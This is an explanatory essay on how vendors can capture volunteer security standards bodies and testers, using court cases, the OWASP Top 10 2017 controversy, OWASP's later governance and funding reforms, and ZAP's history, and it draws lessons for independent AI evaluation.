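# Keeping volunteer security standards bodies independent of vendors, and what AI evaluation can learn

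## What vendor capture means and how it happens

Vendor capture occurs when an organisation that judges products comes to serve the companies that sell them instead of the public it exists to protect. The organisation may write standards, keep a list of known faults or run tests. A vendor is a company whose products the organisation judges; in artificial intelligence (AI), it is the model's developer. Regulators and engineering societies knew of the problem long before computing. Computer security is especially exposed to it because volunteers and small non-profit groups do much of the judging while depending on vendors for money, staff time and data. AI is exposed too. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a field in which the leading developers largely decide what outsiders assess,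 who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns.

### Standards, flaw lists, tests and evaluations

A security standard is a written agreement on how a product should work to be safe. When a browser opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server encrypt their traffic according to a standard called TLS (Transport Layer Security). Because programmers follow the same standard, one company's browser works with another company's server.

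Most standards are voluntary, but a manufacturer can seldom ignore an important one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988) concerned the National Electrical Code, a set of wiring rules from a private fire-safety association. Many state and local governments copied the code into law with little or no change. Private laboratories normally refused to list products that didn't meet the code, and many insurers refused to cover buildings that didn't. As the Court observed, people who agree on a product standard are also agreeing not to make, sell or buy certain products, so companies can profit from what a standard excludes.

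A vulnerability database is a public list of software flaws. The best known is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives each listed flaw a number that is used worldwide. Suppose a school's network administrator reads a warning about a flaw in the email server, and a week later the manufacturer sends a fix. If the warning and the fix carry the same CVE number, she knows the fix is for that flaw.

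Antivirus comparisons are a familiar kind of product test. A laboratory installs rival programs on identical computers, exposes them to the same malicious files, and counts how many files each program blocks and how many false alarms it raises. Shoppers see the results as a rating in a magazine or a logo on the box.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as testing AI models and systems to find out what they can do, how safe they are and what risks they carry. Evaluators often use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. For example, they might give several chatbots the same programming problems, run the code they produce, and rank the models by how much of it works. An audit goes further. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based examination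 of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and the audits it proposes for AI developers rely on non-public information. A laboratory can buy an antivirus program in a shop, but it can't buy a developer's training records or interviews with the developer's staff.

Volunteers and non-profits produce much of this work, partly for economic reasons. A standard or a list of flaws is useful to everyone, including those who paid nothing towards it, so few companies have reason to pay for all of it. If a single vendor kept the list, its competitors would suspect it of going easy on its own products. The experts also work for many different employers, and a neutral body gives them somewhere to meet. Such bodies can grow large. At the time of the U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982), the American Society of Mechanical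 Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and more than 400 codes and standards. It employed full-time staff, but volunteers from industry and government did much of the work.

### Capture and ordinary participation

The usual academic definition of capture comes from the study of government agencies. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as regulation being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry, through the industry's own intent and action. With small changes, the definition also fits a private body, which is captured when its decisions come to serve the companies it judges instead of the public it exists for. A single lapse doesn't count as capture, and neither does an outcome that happens to please a vendor.

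Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the rules or with a different agency. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public still gains overall. Carpenter and Moss expect some weak capture almost everywhere. The distinction affects the remedy. Closing a weakly captured standards body would leave users worse off, so it needs better rules instead.

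Companies have to take part because their employees know how the products work and the companies often hold the only good data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) cites a safety analysis of Waymo's driverless cars that used the company's mileage figures to compare incidents with distance driven. Public incident databases do not allow that comparison. But getting the figures meant involving Waymo in a study of its own product, so the paper calls for transparent methods and, where feasible, independent replication.

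In *Allied Tube*, the Supreme Court similarly accepted that private safety standards can help competition, provided that they rest on objective expert judgment and that procedures stop members with a commercial interest from biasing the result. A vendor can therefore get its way without capturing the standards body. An engineer who shows an open meeting that a proposed rule would disable older equipment is participating, even if the rule then changes to suit her employer. If the employer wins the same change by threatening to withdraw its funding, and users end up less safe, that looks much more like capture.

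### How companies gain influence

The obvious route is money, which may come as a donation, a sponsorship, a membership fee or, often in testing, a fee from the company under test. In that last arrangement, which economists call issuer-pays, the company being judged chooses and pays its judge. Kalkar and colleagues point to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that failed to get a top rating for a bundle of mortgages from one agency could go to another, so an agency that wanted repeat business had reason to be lenient even without a bribe. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) note the same potential conflict where AI evaluators take payment from the developers they assess, and also where evaluators sell those developers other services.

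A company can also take control of the decision itself, through seats and votes. *Allied Tube* is the classic case. In 1980 a maker of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, asked the fire-safety association to approve its product. One of the association's professional panels agreed, so the proposal needed only a majority vote of the members at the annual meeting. The steel conduit industry recruited 230 people to join the association and vote no, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied Tube, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, recruited 155 of them, including the wife of a national sales director. Group leaders with walkie-talkies told the recruits where to sit and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke against the proposal, and few had the technical papers needed to follow the debate. The proposal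 lost by 394 votes to 390. On appeal, the association's board decided that the steel group had circumvented the rules without violating them, and let the vote stand.

Letting an employee do the volunteer work is a less conspicuous way for a vendor to gain influence than packing a meeting. Few unpaid people have time to draft text and answer queries, and whoever does the drafting has a large say in the text. Critics suspected this kind of influence in 2017, when a draft of the OWASP Top 10, a volunteer group's list of web-application risks, matched products that its authors' company sold. *Hydrolevel* documents an older example in detail. A firm called McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for a device that cuts off the fuel when the water in a boiler runs low. In 1971 a newcomer, Hydrolevel, won over one of McDonnell & Miller's important customers with a version that included a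 time delay. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the relevant safety code. He and the subcommittee's chairman helped to draft a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. ASME's staff routinely passed the letter to the chairman, who wrote a reply that cast doubt on time delays.

ASME's name gave the reply commercial value. It went out on ASME stationery, signed by a full-time employee who had not checked it, and McDonnell & Miller told its salesmen to inform customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code. An internal ASME inquiry later cleared everyone without discovering James's part in the original letter. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold its assets for salvage value. The Supreme Court held ASME liable anyway, reasoning that a standards body lends its reputation to the people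 who speak for it and is best placed to stop them abusing it. If the body were liable only for acts it had approved, the Court added, it would have an incentive to supervise its volunteers as little as possible.

A vendor that controls data and access can shape a finding before anyone writes it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers who share non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that a developer with too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence, or at least their credibility. Security has a similar problem, because many vendors assign the CVE numbers for flaws in their own products.

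Finally, a company can threaten to sue or to leave. A small non-profit may be unable to afford even a lawsuit it would win, and a product comparison is much less useful to readers without the market leader. According to Adan and colleagues, researchers who probe AI models risk losing their access or facing legal action. Drawing on earlier work, they also describe an implicit pressure on researchers who depend on industry infrastructure to avoid findings that might endanger future access. This is the hardest route to document, because there is no record of the tests people were too afraid to run.

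### Shortage of money and dependence on one payer

Some failures look like capture but have another cause. A volunteer database that falls months behind may suit the vendors whose flaws it has not yet listed, but if the delay happened because nobody paid for editors, no vendor has influenced its judgment. Adan and colleagues separate the two problems in their account of independent evaluation. They ask whether evaluators can reach and publish their own conclusions without undue influence, and whether they have the means to run tests, repeat them and continue over time. More money helps an evaluator that can publish freely but has precarious funding, while one that has excellent equipment but a contract restricting what it may say needs the contract changed.

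Dependence on a single funder is a separate weakness, and careful legal design does not entirely remove it. Kalkar and colleagues discuss the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against decisions by the social media company Meta to remove or keep content. Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years. The trust, not Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and separate trustees must consent before a contract ends. But the board still relies wholly on Meta to keep putting money into the trust, so Meta can end the board's work without interfering in its decisions.

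The funder can also be a government. The CVE programme's US funding nearly lapsed in 2025. A government usually has no product to protect, but its budgets and priorities change. Mixed funding spreads the risk, as at the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. Its research and review committees work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

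### What counts as evidence

Carpenter and Moss complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. One of their examples is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator. He predicted that the commission would come to take "the business and railroad view of things." The letter shows only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, but writers have quoted it ever since as proof that they did.

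Carpenter and Moss instead ask an analyst to do three things. The first is to state what the public interest required, specifically enough that others could show the statement to be wrong. The second is to show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry. The third is to show that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls this an exceptionally demanding definition, and notes that Carpenter and Moss concede that probably no case meets it without controversy.

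The most useful evidence of capture in a standards body or tester is a change to a standard or test that favours a vendor and has no sound technical reason, or an adverse finding that somebody suppressed, delayed or softened. Successive drafts, minutes, votes and contracts can show either.

*Hydrolevel* is a clear case by that measure. The appeals court pointed out that the reasoning in the ASME letter was unsound, since a cutoff set high enough in the boiler could act after a delay and still stop the fuel in time. ASME's own committee later wrote that the code was never meant to prohibit time delays. *Allied Tube* is less clear. The company admitted that it had conspired to exclude plastic conduit and had a financial interest in doing so, and the jury found that it had subverted the association's process. But there was also a scientific basis for concern that burning plastic would give off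 toxic fumes in high-rise buildings, and the jury accepted that the company acted partly from a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. It is therefore uncertain whether the corrupted vote harmed safety. The association approved plastic conduit for low buildings in 1984 and for all buildings in 1987.

A conflict of interest is weaker evidence than any of this. The US Institute of Medicine defines it as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment, and *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* adopts that definition. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for planning clinical trials, says the term implies a risk and does not indicate wrongdoing. The guideline also cites a study of 190 randomised trials, in which those whose authors declared conflicts reported more positive results than the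 others. That is a good reason to examine such trials more closely, but it does not show which of them, if any, went wrong.

AI evaluation has to distinguish between having a tie to a vendor and being captured by one. According to *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a small number of laboratories, consortia and individual organisations produce most of the tests used for serious comparisons of leading models, and most of them have some tie of employment, funding or access to the systems they evaluate. If any such tie were proof of capture, almost the whole field would count as captured, and the term would no longer distinguish a biased benchmark from an honest one.

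### Five questions for any such body

Since proof is rare, it helps to assess how exposed a body is to vendor capture before anything has gone wrong. Most of the information needed is usually in its accounts, bylaws and contracts.

- Who pays, how much of the total comes from the largest payer, and can a company choose its own judge?
- Who decides, and must people with a conflict of interest step out of the decision (recusal)?
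- Who contributes the drafts, the data and the working hours, and who employs them?
- Who may publish, and can a company delay, edit or block an unfavourable result?
- What happens if a company leaves? A body that would lose its budget, its data or its access to the product has reason to keep that company content, whatever its bylaws say about independence.

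## The OWASP Top 10 draft that matched its authors' products

OWASP, the Open Web Application Security Project, is a volunteer community that publishes free guides and tools for writing secure software. *Connector August 2017* (2017), an OWASP newsletter, reports over 40,000 participants, but only 2,000 paid or honorary members and six staff. The members elect unpaid directors to run the US non-profit foundation that owns the OWASP name.

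OWASP's best-known publication is the Top 10, a ranked list of the most serious security risks in web applications, which are programs people use through a browser, such as online banking or webmail. OWASP first published the list in 2003 and has revised it roughly every three or four years. Injection ranked first in 2013 and 2017. In a typical injection attack, the attacker types a database command into a box meant for a customer's name, and a carelessly written program runs the command.

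Nobody has to follow the Top 10, but many other organisations and standards refer to it. *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017) lists the payment card industry's security standard and the US Federal Trade Commission as examples. Many companies also use the list to check whether their security work is complete, according to a marketing e-book from the vendor Contrast Security (2021). When a new category appears, a security manager may have to show her bosses or auditors that she has dealt with it, which makes it easy for a vendor to sell her a product for that category.

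The 2013 edition of the OWASP Top 10 added a category for using components with known vulnerabilities, meaning ready-made code that programmers borrow and then fail to update. Williams and Wichers noted that by 2017 many free and commercial tools had appeared to deal with the problem, and they gave the list part of the credit. The problem was real and the attention helped users, but it also helped the companies that sold the tools.

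### Contrast and the OWASP Benchmark, 2015–16

OWASP had one dispute over vendor neutrality before the 2017 draft, also involving Contrast Security. The company sells software that finds flaws in web applications and blocks attacks on them. Its co-founder and chief technology officer, Jeff Williams, had created the Top 10 and chaired OWASP for nine years. In January 2015, OWASP (2015) welcomed Contrast as a premier corporate member, one of its sponsors.

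In August 2015, OWASP released the Benchmark, a test for security tools, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. It was a mock application with about 21,000 test cases, some of them real flaws and others harmless code that looked flawed. A month later, Contrast Security's press release *Cyber Security Benchmark Highlights Legacy Product Failures* (2015) reported an accuracy of 92% for Contrast's product and 33% for the best of the others.

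Static tools read a program's code without running it, and dynamic tools attack the running program from outside. Contrast's interactive tool puts sensors inside the program and monitors it while somebody uses it. The Benchmark scored each tool as the percentage of real flaws it flagged minus the percentage of harmless cases it flagged. A tool that flagged everything would score 100 minus 100, or zero, the same as a tool that flagged nothing.

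Veracode (2015), which sold competing tools but also resold Contrast's, criticised both the scoring and the set-up. A tool that caught 65% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless cases would score 30. Veracode wanted the two percentages published separately because some customers can accept false alarms. It also pointed out that the Benchmark came with a script that filled in every input form in the mock application. Interactive tools can only examine the parts of a program that somebody exercises, so the script gave them much more coverage than an ordinary test would. Veracode suggested multiplying their scores by a realistic coverage figure, such as 0.65, which would cut Contrast's 92% to about 60%, still well ahead of 33%.

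The OWASP board was more concerned about the use of OWASP's name. Several directors met the project's leaders and the vendor in October, and the board held a two-hour meeting about it in November. In December, the board moved the Benchmark back to Incubator status, the lowest of OWASP's three project tiers, until the project had several community supporters and was independent of vendors (OWASP, 2016). The board also added both requirements to its reviews of all projects and set out to tighten the rules on using OWASP's brand. It still thought the Benchmark was worth developing, but was "not comfortable" with how Contrast had used an early and technically limited project to promote a product.

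The Benchmark's page later carried an appeal for additional co-leaders to make it "a much more community driven project". The advertising seems to have continued, because a Contrast Security paper, apparently from January 2017, gives the company's product a score of 100%. OWASP could restrict the use of its name and logo, but it could not stop a vendor from running the test and announcing the result, because the Benchmark was open source.

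### The first draft of 2017

In spring 2017 Dave Wichers, who led the Top 10 project, and Williams, his co-author, published a near-final draft, or release candidate, for public comment. They had based it mainly on 11 large datasets covering more than 50,000 applications and APIs (the interfaces through which programs exchange data). Eight of the datasets came from consultancies and three from product vendors. Contrast and Aspect Security had each supplied one. Wichers had co-founded Aspect, a consultancy that had led work on the list since 2003.

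The draft had two new categories, and the disputed one was "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection". Williams and Wichers wrote that most applications and APIs could not properly detect, prevent or respond to attacks. An attacker could try one attack after another, and the application would reject each one without detecting that somebody was probing it. The draft suggested three kinds of remedy: a web application firewall, which filters traffic before it reaches the application; runtime application self-protection (RASP), which blocks attacks from inside the running application; and AppSensor, a free OWASP project.

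Contrast sold RASP, so in the draft he co-wrote, Williams was telling readers that most applications lacked a kind of protection his own company offered. The draft matched Contrast's products in particular, since Aspect was a consultancy.

The new project team later summarised the complaints in *OWASP Top 10 2017*, a set of slides that David Johansson, a security consultant, presented. According to the slides, critics said that the two new categories amounted to "failure to buy a tool" and came from a vendor who both set the standard and owned the market for that type of tool. The slides describe the criticism as "valid and invalid" without specifying which parts were valid. CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* reports that some people on Twitter alleged corruption and nepotism.

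Other critics had an objection that did not depend on who employed Williams. Most items on the list were faults in a program, while A7 was the absence of a defence. Burglar alarms are useful, but "no burglar alarm" would look out of place on a surveyor's list of common faults in houses, next to rotten beams and unsafe wiring.

### The authors' defence and the objections

Williams defended both the process and the category in *Adding "A7"* (2017). He pointed out that anyone could contribute data, join the mailing list or comment on the draft, though very few people did the work. He said the project had always used expert judgement as well as data, to get the industry to act on problems early. In 2007 it had added cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious web page makes a visitor's browser send a command, such as a money transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. The 2013 category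 on outdated components was another example, and critics had accused Aspect of profiting from that one too.

He argued that attackers could probe most applications undetected until they found a weakness, and that years of trying to write cleaner code had not solved the problem. He said developers could start detecting attacks at once, without buying anything, by making their programs recognise requests that no legitimate user could send, and that free projects existed to help them. He also said that Contrast would not be the only vendor to gain, since more than 20 sold RASP, and that Contrast and Aspect both benefited far more from older entries such as injection. He invited critics who concluded that the new categories made no sense to help find something better.

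Much of this is persuasive, especially the argument that a list based only on past data will miss new problems. Andrew van der Stock, who later took over the project, recalled that there was no data on cross-site request forgery in 2007, although nearly every application was vulnerable to it. The commercial part of the defence is weaker. Injection may well have brought Contrast more business than A7 ever would, but it was already on the list, and a bigger market for RASP would have helped Contrast as well as its competitors. Williams also defended A7 mainly as expert judgement, asking "why not try the experiment?", although the draft had attributed it to the data call.

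Matt Tesauro, a former OWASP director and the senior staff member responsible for its projects, thought the process had been sound. On the OWASP blog, he called it the "most open and visible release to date." The project had publicly called for data in May 2016, accepted contributions without significant restrictions, put the data online and asked for comments well before the final version. He had seen no breach of OWASP's policies or norms, and he asked anyone who had seen one to send him the details.

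But following the rules proved little about the conflict of interest, because the rules barely covered it. The bylaws in force that May (OWASP, 2017) required directors, officers and staff to disclose conflicts, and barred anyone with a conflict from the decision. They did not mention project leaders, so Wichers and Williams could decide what went into OWASP's most influential document without being subject to the conflict rules that applied to a junior employee.

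Waratek's call to remove A7 carried particular weight because Waratek was another RASP vendor and said it could presumably benefit from the category. It argued that the list was useful because it described known risks, that lacking a particular product was not a vulnerability in the usual sense, and that A7 would fit better in other OWASP lists. It also thought that even an apparent conflict of interest threatened OWASP's credibility. It said vendors should supply data and expertise, but "no vendor should provide leadership if it appears to benefit them."

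Waratek was arguing against its immediate commercial interest, which makes the statement more credible than an ordinary complaint from a competitor. But because it competed with Contrast, it might reasonably have preferred a smaller market to one in which Contrast's technology chief helped write the standard.

The dispute is good evidence of a conflict of interest but only weak evidence of capture. There was a serious technical case for A7, and the known evidence does not show that Williams proposed it to sell RASP. A7 also never reached a final list. The openness that Williams and Tesauro cited in defending the draft also gave critics the chance to stop it.

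### How OWASP repaired the process

Wichers and Williams handed over the project in late May 2017, before the comment period ended. Their successor, Van der Stock, had worked on the Top 10 since 2007 and was a senior consultant at Synopsys. He soon recruited three colleagues: Neil Smithline, who had taken part since 2004, Torsten Gigler, who had translated the list into German, and Brian Glas, who analysed the data. Wichers stayed involved and helped to work out the new process at an OWASP summit in London in June.

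In response to the charge of vendor control, summit participants agreed to ask the board to require every flagship project, the top tier, to have at least two leaders from different firms. Projects would have six months to comply. According to the summit notes (OWASP, 2017), the aim was to avoid vendor lock-in, "either real or perceived".

This was a milder remedy than Waratek's. It did not keep out people whose employers had a commercial interest in application security. Synopsys, van der Stock's employer, advised clients on the subject and supplied data for the revised list. A ban would have excluded many of the people who knew enough to do the work. With two unrelated leaders, a category that suited one leader's employer would at least need the agreement of a leader who worked elsewhere.

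The new leaders then changed how categories got onto the list. Under the plan they published in August, eight of the ten would come from data about flaws that testers had found. The other two would come from a survey in which people working in the industry ranked the four categories they considered most important from a list of candidates. Previously, the authors had relied on their own foresight to include emerging problems. The new plan still left room for such problems but, at least in principle, the authors would no longer choose them.

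They also reopened the call for data. More than 40 contributors responded, and the final analysis used 23 of their datasets, covering over 114,000 applications, more than twice as many as the first draft. Automated scanners report so many flaws that they can swamp what human testers find, so Glas worked on balancing the two. Late in the process, figures from Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, supported the team's ranking. This was a useful check because bug bounties pay researchers only for confirmed flaws.

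The text moved to GitHub, a website where programmers keep shared files and a record of each change. Readers could see who had suggested an edit and how the editors had dealt with it. By the final release, the team had closed more than 370 issues and recorded 650 sets of changes. The data was also on GitHub, so a sceptic could rerun the analysis and publish a different list, though not under OWASP's name.

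Finally, the leaders promised that developers could deal with every item on the list without paid tools or services. This directly addressed the complaint about "failure to buy a tool". This promise would not necessarily have ruled out A7, which also pointed readers to AppSensor, but it would have required the authors to show that a free remedy was good enough.

Wichers and Williams had planned to publish in July or August, but all this delayed the final list until 20 November. OWASP announced the release in *Your 2018 Board has been elected* (2017), a blog page named after other news from that day.

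### What replaced A7

The survey drew more than 500 responses and led to two new entries: insecure deserialization, and insufficient logging and monitoring. Insecure deserialization is a flaw in how programs unpack data they receive, which can let an attacker insert harmful instructions. The new entries replaced the draft's A7 and its other new category, on poorly protected APIs. The final list's A7 is cross-site scripting, an old category that moved down from third place.

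Van der Stock thought the response was large enough to "safely claim consensus" on the two entries, which is generous for an open online survey with self-selected respondents. The leaders still used their own judgement, and they explained publicly why they had not taken the respondents' top two choices. In October van der Stock told CyberScoop that the exposure of personal information was the clear favourite, followed by access control, with deserialization a close third. The leaders passed over some popular choices because the data had already put them on the list, and they rewrote an existing entry to concentrate on personal information.

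The new logging and monitoring category kept a good part of what Williams had wanted. Like A7, it concerns organisations that fail to notice an attack. Van der Stock acknowledged that many people considered it a missing control and not a weakness, which was also the conceptual objection to A7, and vendors sell logging products too. The main difference was how the new category got onto the list. A survey had chosen it, and the project's leaders no longer included an executive of a company that sold the recommended remedy.

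Glas was still on the leadership team when the next edition appeared in September 2021. Contrast Security (2021) invited him to explain the data and process behind it on its blog. Contrast also published an e-book that month to explain to customers how its software deals with the new categories. Any vendor can use the list this way without gaining any say over what it contains.

### OWASP's present rules

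In 2017 OWASP's bylaws let companies be members and gave each member a vote on designated matters. The current bylaws (OWASP, 2024), which the board last updated in December 2025, give votes only to individual members, one each. Companies can still support OWASP financially.

Individual voting is a limited protection, because a company can pay for people to join, as in *Allied Tube*. OWASP may be more exposed than its thousands of participants would suggest, because turnout in its elections is often low, as van der Stock (2025), by then its executive director, noted in *Board Director's Policy, Anti-Trust Policy, and Commitment Agreement*. The policy he was presenting changes the voting method from 2026. Under the old system, the largest organised group could in principle win every open seat. Members will now rank the candidates, and the single transferable vote will share out the seats roughly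 in proportion to support. With four seats open, a group needs about a fifth of the votes for each seat it wins. That makes it harder for one employer's staff to take over the board, although it may make a single seat easier to get.

The bylaws provide for five to nine directors and limit each to two two-year terms in any ten years. They set no limit on how many directors may work for the same employer, though the separate directors' policy, which contains the detailed election rules, could. Directors must also sign OWASP's *Board of Directors Commitment Agreement*, in which they promise to put OWASP's interests above their own and their employer's. This promise helps a director who wants to resist pressure from her company, but it does little when several directors from the same company sincerely agree.

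OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021) sets the main rules for projects such as the Top 10. Leaders serve as individuals, so a company whose employee resigns has no right to name a replacement. Each project must have between two and five leaders, but the policy does not require them to work for different firms. It also omits the part of the summit's proposal that dealt most directly with vendor control.

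Projects must also use open licences, which let anyone copy and adapt their work, and the policy explicitly allows people to fork a project and continue it outside OWASP. The threat of a fork is strongest for software, because users can switch to a copy that works just as well. It is weaker for the Top 10, because critics of the 2017 draft could have published a better list, but the companies and regulators that refer to the OWASP Top 10 would have had no particular reason to notice it.

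In September 2024, the board adopted OWASP's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2024). It requires everyone who takes part in OWASP's activities to declare real or perceived conflicts and to withdraw from the related discussions and decisions. A Top 10 leader whose employer would benefit from a new category must now disclose that and leave the decision about the category to others. In 2017, the bylaws did not impose that duty on project leaders.

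The detailed procedure is much narrower. It covers directors, principal officers, employees and members of committees with powers from the board, and it concerns their financial interests in organisations that do business with OWASP. It suits cases like the one van der Stock put to the board in *E-Vote Motion* (2026), when OWASP wanted to hire a former staff member as a contractor and the risks were a conflict of interest and an unfair price. A project leader whose employer sells the product that a list recommends may have no contract with OWASP. The general duty applies to her, but the procedure has no rule for who decides whether she has a conflict or who takes over her part of the work.

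OWASP's *Antitrust Policy for Board of Directors*, which the board approved in December 2025, fills some of the gap. It requires directors with a conflict to disclose it and stay out of the discussion and the vote. The current text also covers project leaders, contributors and maintainers. Its list of things to avoid includes using OWASP's influence to benefit a particular company, which is what critics suspected in 2017, but that passage is addressed to board members.

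## How OWASP pays for its projects

OWASP also keeps sponsors at a distance by passing all funds through its foundation. Under its project policy, a project such as the Top 10 is not a legal entity. It may not hold a bank account or collect donations through PayPal, and its leaders cannot sign a contract with a company. The foundation signs any agreement.

These rules make it hard for a vendor to buy influence over a project quietly. A company that wants to fund a new guide must deal with the foundation, and the project has to name its funders on its web page. But the rules also make it hard to pay anybody a steady wage. OWASP's *Grants Policy* (2021) limits each grant to 12 months, and OWASP usually pays after a volunteer has delivered an agreed piece of work. A grant can cover a sabbatical of up to a year, but OWASP is likely to negotiate or refuse a request for salary payments. It also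 deducts 10% for administration from a gift reserved for a particular purpose, and after a year it may spend any remainder on something else.

Volunteers can revise a list of risks every few years under these conditions, but software that needs constant maintenance is harder to sustain. Simon Bennetts launched ZAP (Zed Attack Proxy) in 2010 as a free tool that looks for flaws in a running web application by attacking it from outside. He considered two full-time developers the bare minimum for ZAP, and estimated that companies with equivalent products had hundreds of people working on them.

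### The open letter of February 2023

In February 2023, a group of OWASP contributors sent the board an open letter. Two directors, Mark Curphey, who had founded OWASP, and Glenn ten Cate, were among the signatories. OWASP's *February 2023 Public Board / Leaders' Meeting* (2023) lists their five requests:

- a public plan that names the most important projects and explains how to fund them
- a governance structure with more access and participation for corporate practitioners, governments, major sponsors and key technology providers
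- enough money to sustain and improve the projects, probably $5 million to $10 million a year, to pay for developers, community managers and other staff
- better infrastructure and services, so that project leaders could concentrate on their projects
- active management of the projects and local chapters

The signatories believed that OWASP needed to give sponsors a larger role to attract money, and that it could do so while remaining independent of vendors. They wanted a reply and a plan within 30 days, and raised the possibility of starting their own community.

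OWASP's *February 2023 Agenda/Minutes* (2023) reported that the foundation held $2,715,708 at the end of January and that its projects had brought in $5,368 that month. Security Boulevard's *Is a Project Exodus From OWASP Looming?*, an opinion piece sympathetic to the letter, contrasted the foundation's cash with the $5,368, which it described as income for flagship projects. The comparison is misleading because the $5,368 covered only one month and did not show how much the foundation spent on projects. Still, ZAP's share of that income was $100, which would not have paid a developer for a day.

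The foundation could have afforded to spend more on projects, but not the $5 million or more a year proposed in the letter. Its reserves would cover at least ten months of spending, compared with a non-profit average of six months according to its finance report. But it was spending only about $3 million a year on everything, including conferences. Even if it had put all its cash toward the proposal, the money would have run out within seven months.

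Most of the money would therefore have had to come from outside, and large donors might want a say in return. In late February, the board discussed appointing some or all directors instead of electing them. One model was the Open Source Security Foundation, which gives large donors board seats, according to OWASP's *February 2023 Continuing Strategy Meeting* (2023). OWASP did not adopt that model. A milder option was to let the executive director appoint up to two advisers with professional board experience.

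Van der Stock, the executive director, answered the letter in early March. He wrote that the foundation had reformed project funding and spent twice as much on projects as on local chapters in 2022. Security Boulevard found that the reply lacked detail and that much of the substance on governance and planning was still to come. On 16 March, Curphey asked each director what had to change before the foundation could respond to the letter. He then resigned from the board, according to OWASP's *March 2023 Videoconference* (2023).

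The letter itself also drew criticism. FAUN.dev's *The (de)Evolution of OWASP* summarises one critic's view that centrally managed projects would damage what a scattered volunteer community does well, such as discovering new talent and letting people solve problems locally. The critic wanted OWASP to concentrate on those strengths and work with existing open source foundations on projects that needed more support.

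In April 2023, the volunteers behind SAMM, a model for assessing how well an organisation builds secure software, asked the OWASP board for $800,000 over four years to hire paid contributors. The directors discussed the budget, fundraising and vendor neutrality, but OWASP's *April 2023 Agenda/Minutes* (2023) lists only follow-up meetings as the outcome. Even if the money had been available, a four-year programme would not have fitted into a 12-month grant.

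Conflicts of interest made outside money harder to accept. The consultancy Accenture had offered $100,000 for a trial of OWASP certification, a possible new source of income. About $90,000 of it would have gone to the company of Grant Ongers, a director who later chaired the board, for work on the trial. Ten Cate accused Ongers of arranging the grant without the board's knowledge. Ongers (2023) replied in *Vote of no confidence* that he had pointed out his conflict and abstained, and that the board had turned the money down. Ongers had also accused ten Cate of failing to disclose a tie to the Linux Foundation, a large non-profit that supports open source software. Ten Cate replied that the disclosure form was not the issue and that Ongers was venting his anger over departures such as ZAP's. Ten Cate resigned that day, 24 August 2023, and the board then voted 6–0 to remove him.

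### ZAP after OWASP

OWASP's rules restrict payments to a project, but they had never prevented vendors from paying for work on ZAP, because a company can employ the project's leader. Simon Bennetts, who leads ZAP, had relied on sponsors to fund his work since 2012. One of them was Jit, a security company whose platform used ZAP. CTech's *Simon Bennetts joins Jit.io* reports that he was expected to continue working on ZAP there.

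In August 2023, ZAP left OWASP for the new Software Security Project, which was due to become part of the Linux Foundation. The move increased ZAP's full-time staff from one to two, according to ZAP (2023). But the promised funding never arrived, and by March 2024 the plan to join the Linux Foundation was no longer going ahead. The company Crash Override then agreed to pay Bennetts and a colleague to spend 80% of their time on ZAP for two years. ZAP's core team kept control of the project's plans and intellectual property.

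Bennetts reviewed options for longer-term funding on the ZAP blog (2024). Donations had never come close to covering the work. Many companies sold online services that used ZAP, as its Apache open source licence allowed, but most of the larger ones had never supported it or had not done so recently. He planned to offer support contracts, consultancy and paid development of particular features. If there was little interest after three months, he would consider offering ZAP under either the AGPL, a stricter open source licence, or a paid commercial licence. The AGPL requires a company that runs a modified version as an online service to share its changes with users, so those that wanted to keep their changes private would have a reason to pay. Bennetts recognised that companies might instead stay with the old version or fork it.

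In September 2024, the security vendor Checkmarx hired Bennetts and ZAP's two other leaders to work on both ZAP and Checkmarx's own testing product, which was built on ZAP. The tool became "ZAP by Checkmarx", but the project promised that its core team would stay in control and keep the Apache licence (ZAP, 2024). Bennetts acknowledged that Checkmarx would have "a direct influence on our roadmap", though he expected its priorities to match what users had already requested.

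This history suggests that OWASP's rules were only part of ZAP's problem. After leaving OWASP, ZAP could sign contracts and sell services, but a year later its leaders were working for a vendor. The companies that profited from ZAP had little reason to pay for a program they could use for free.

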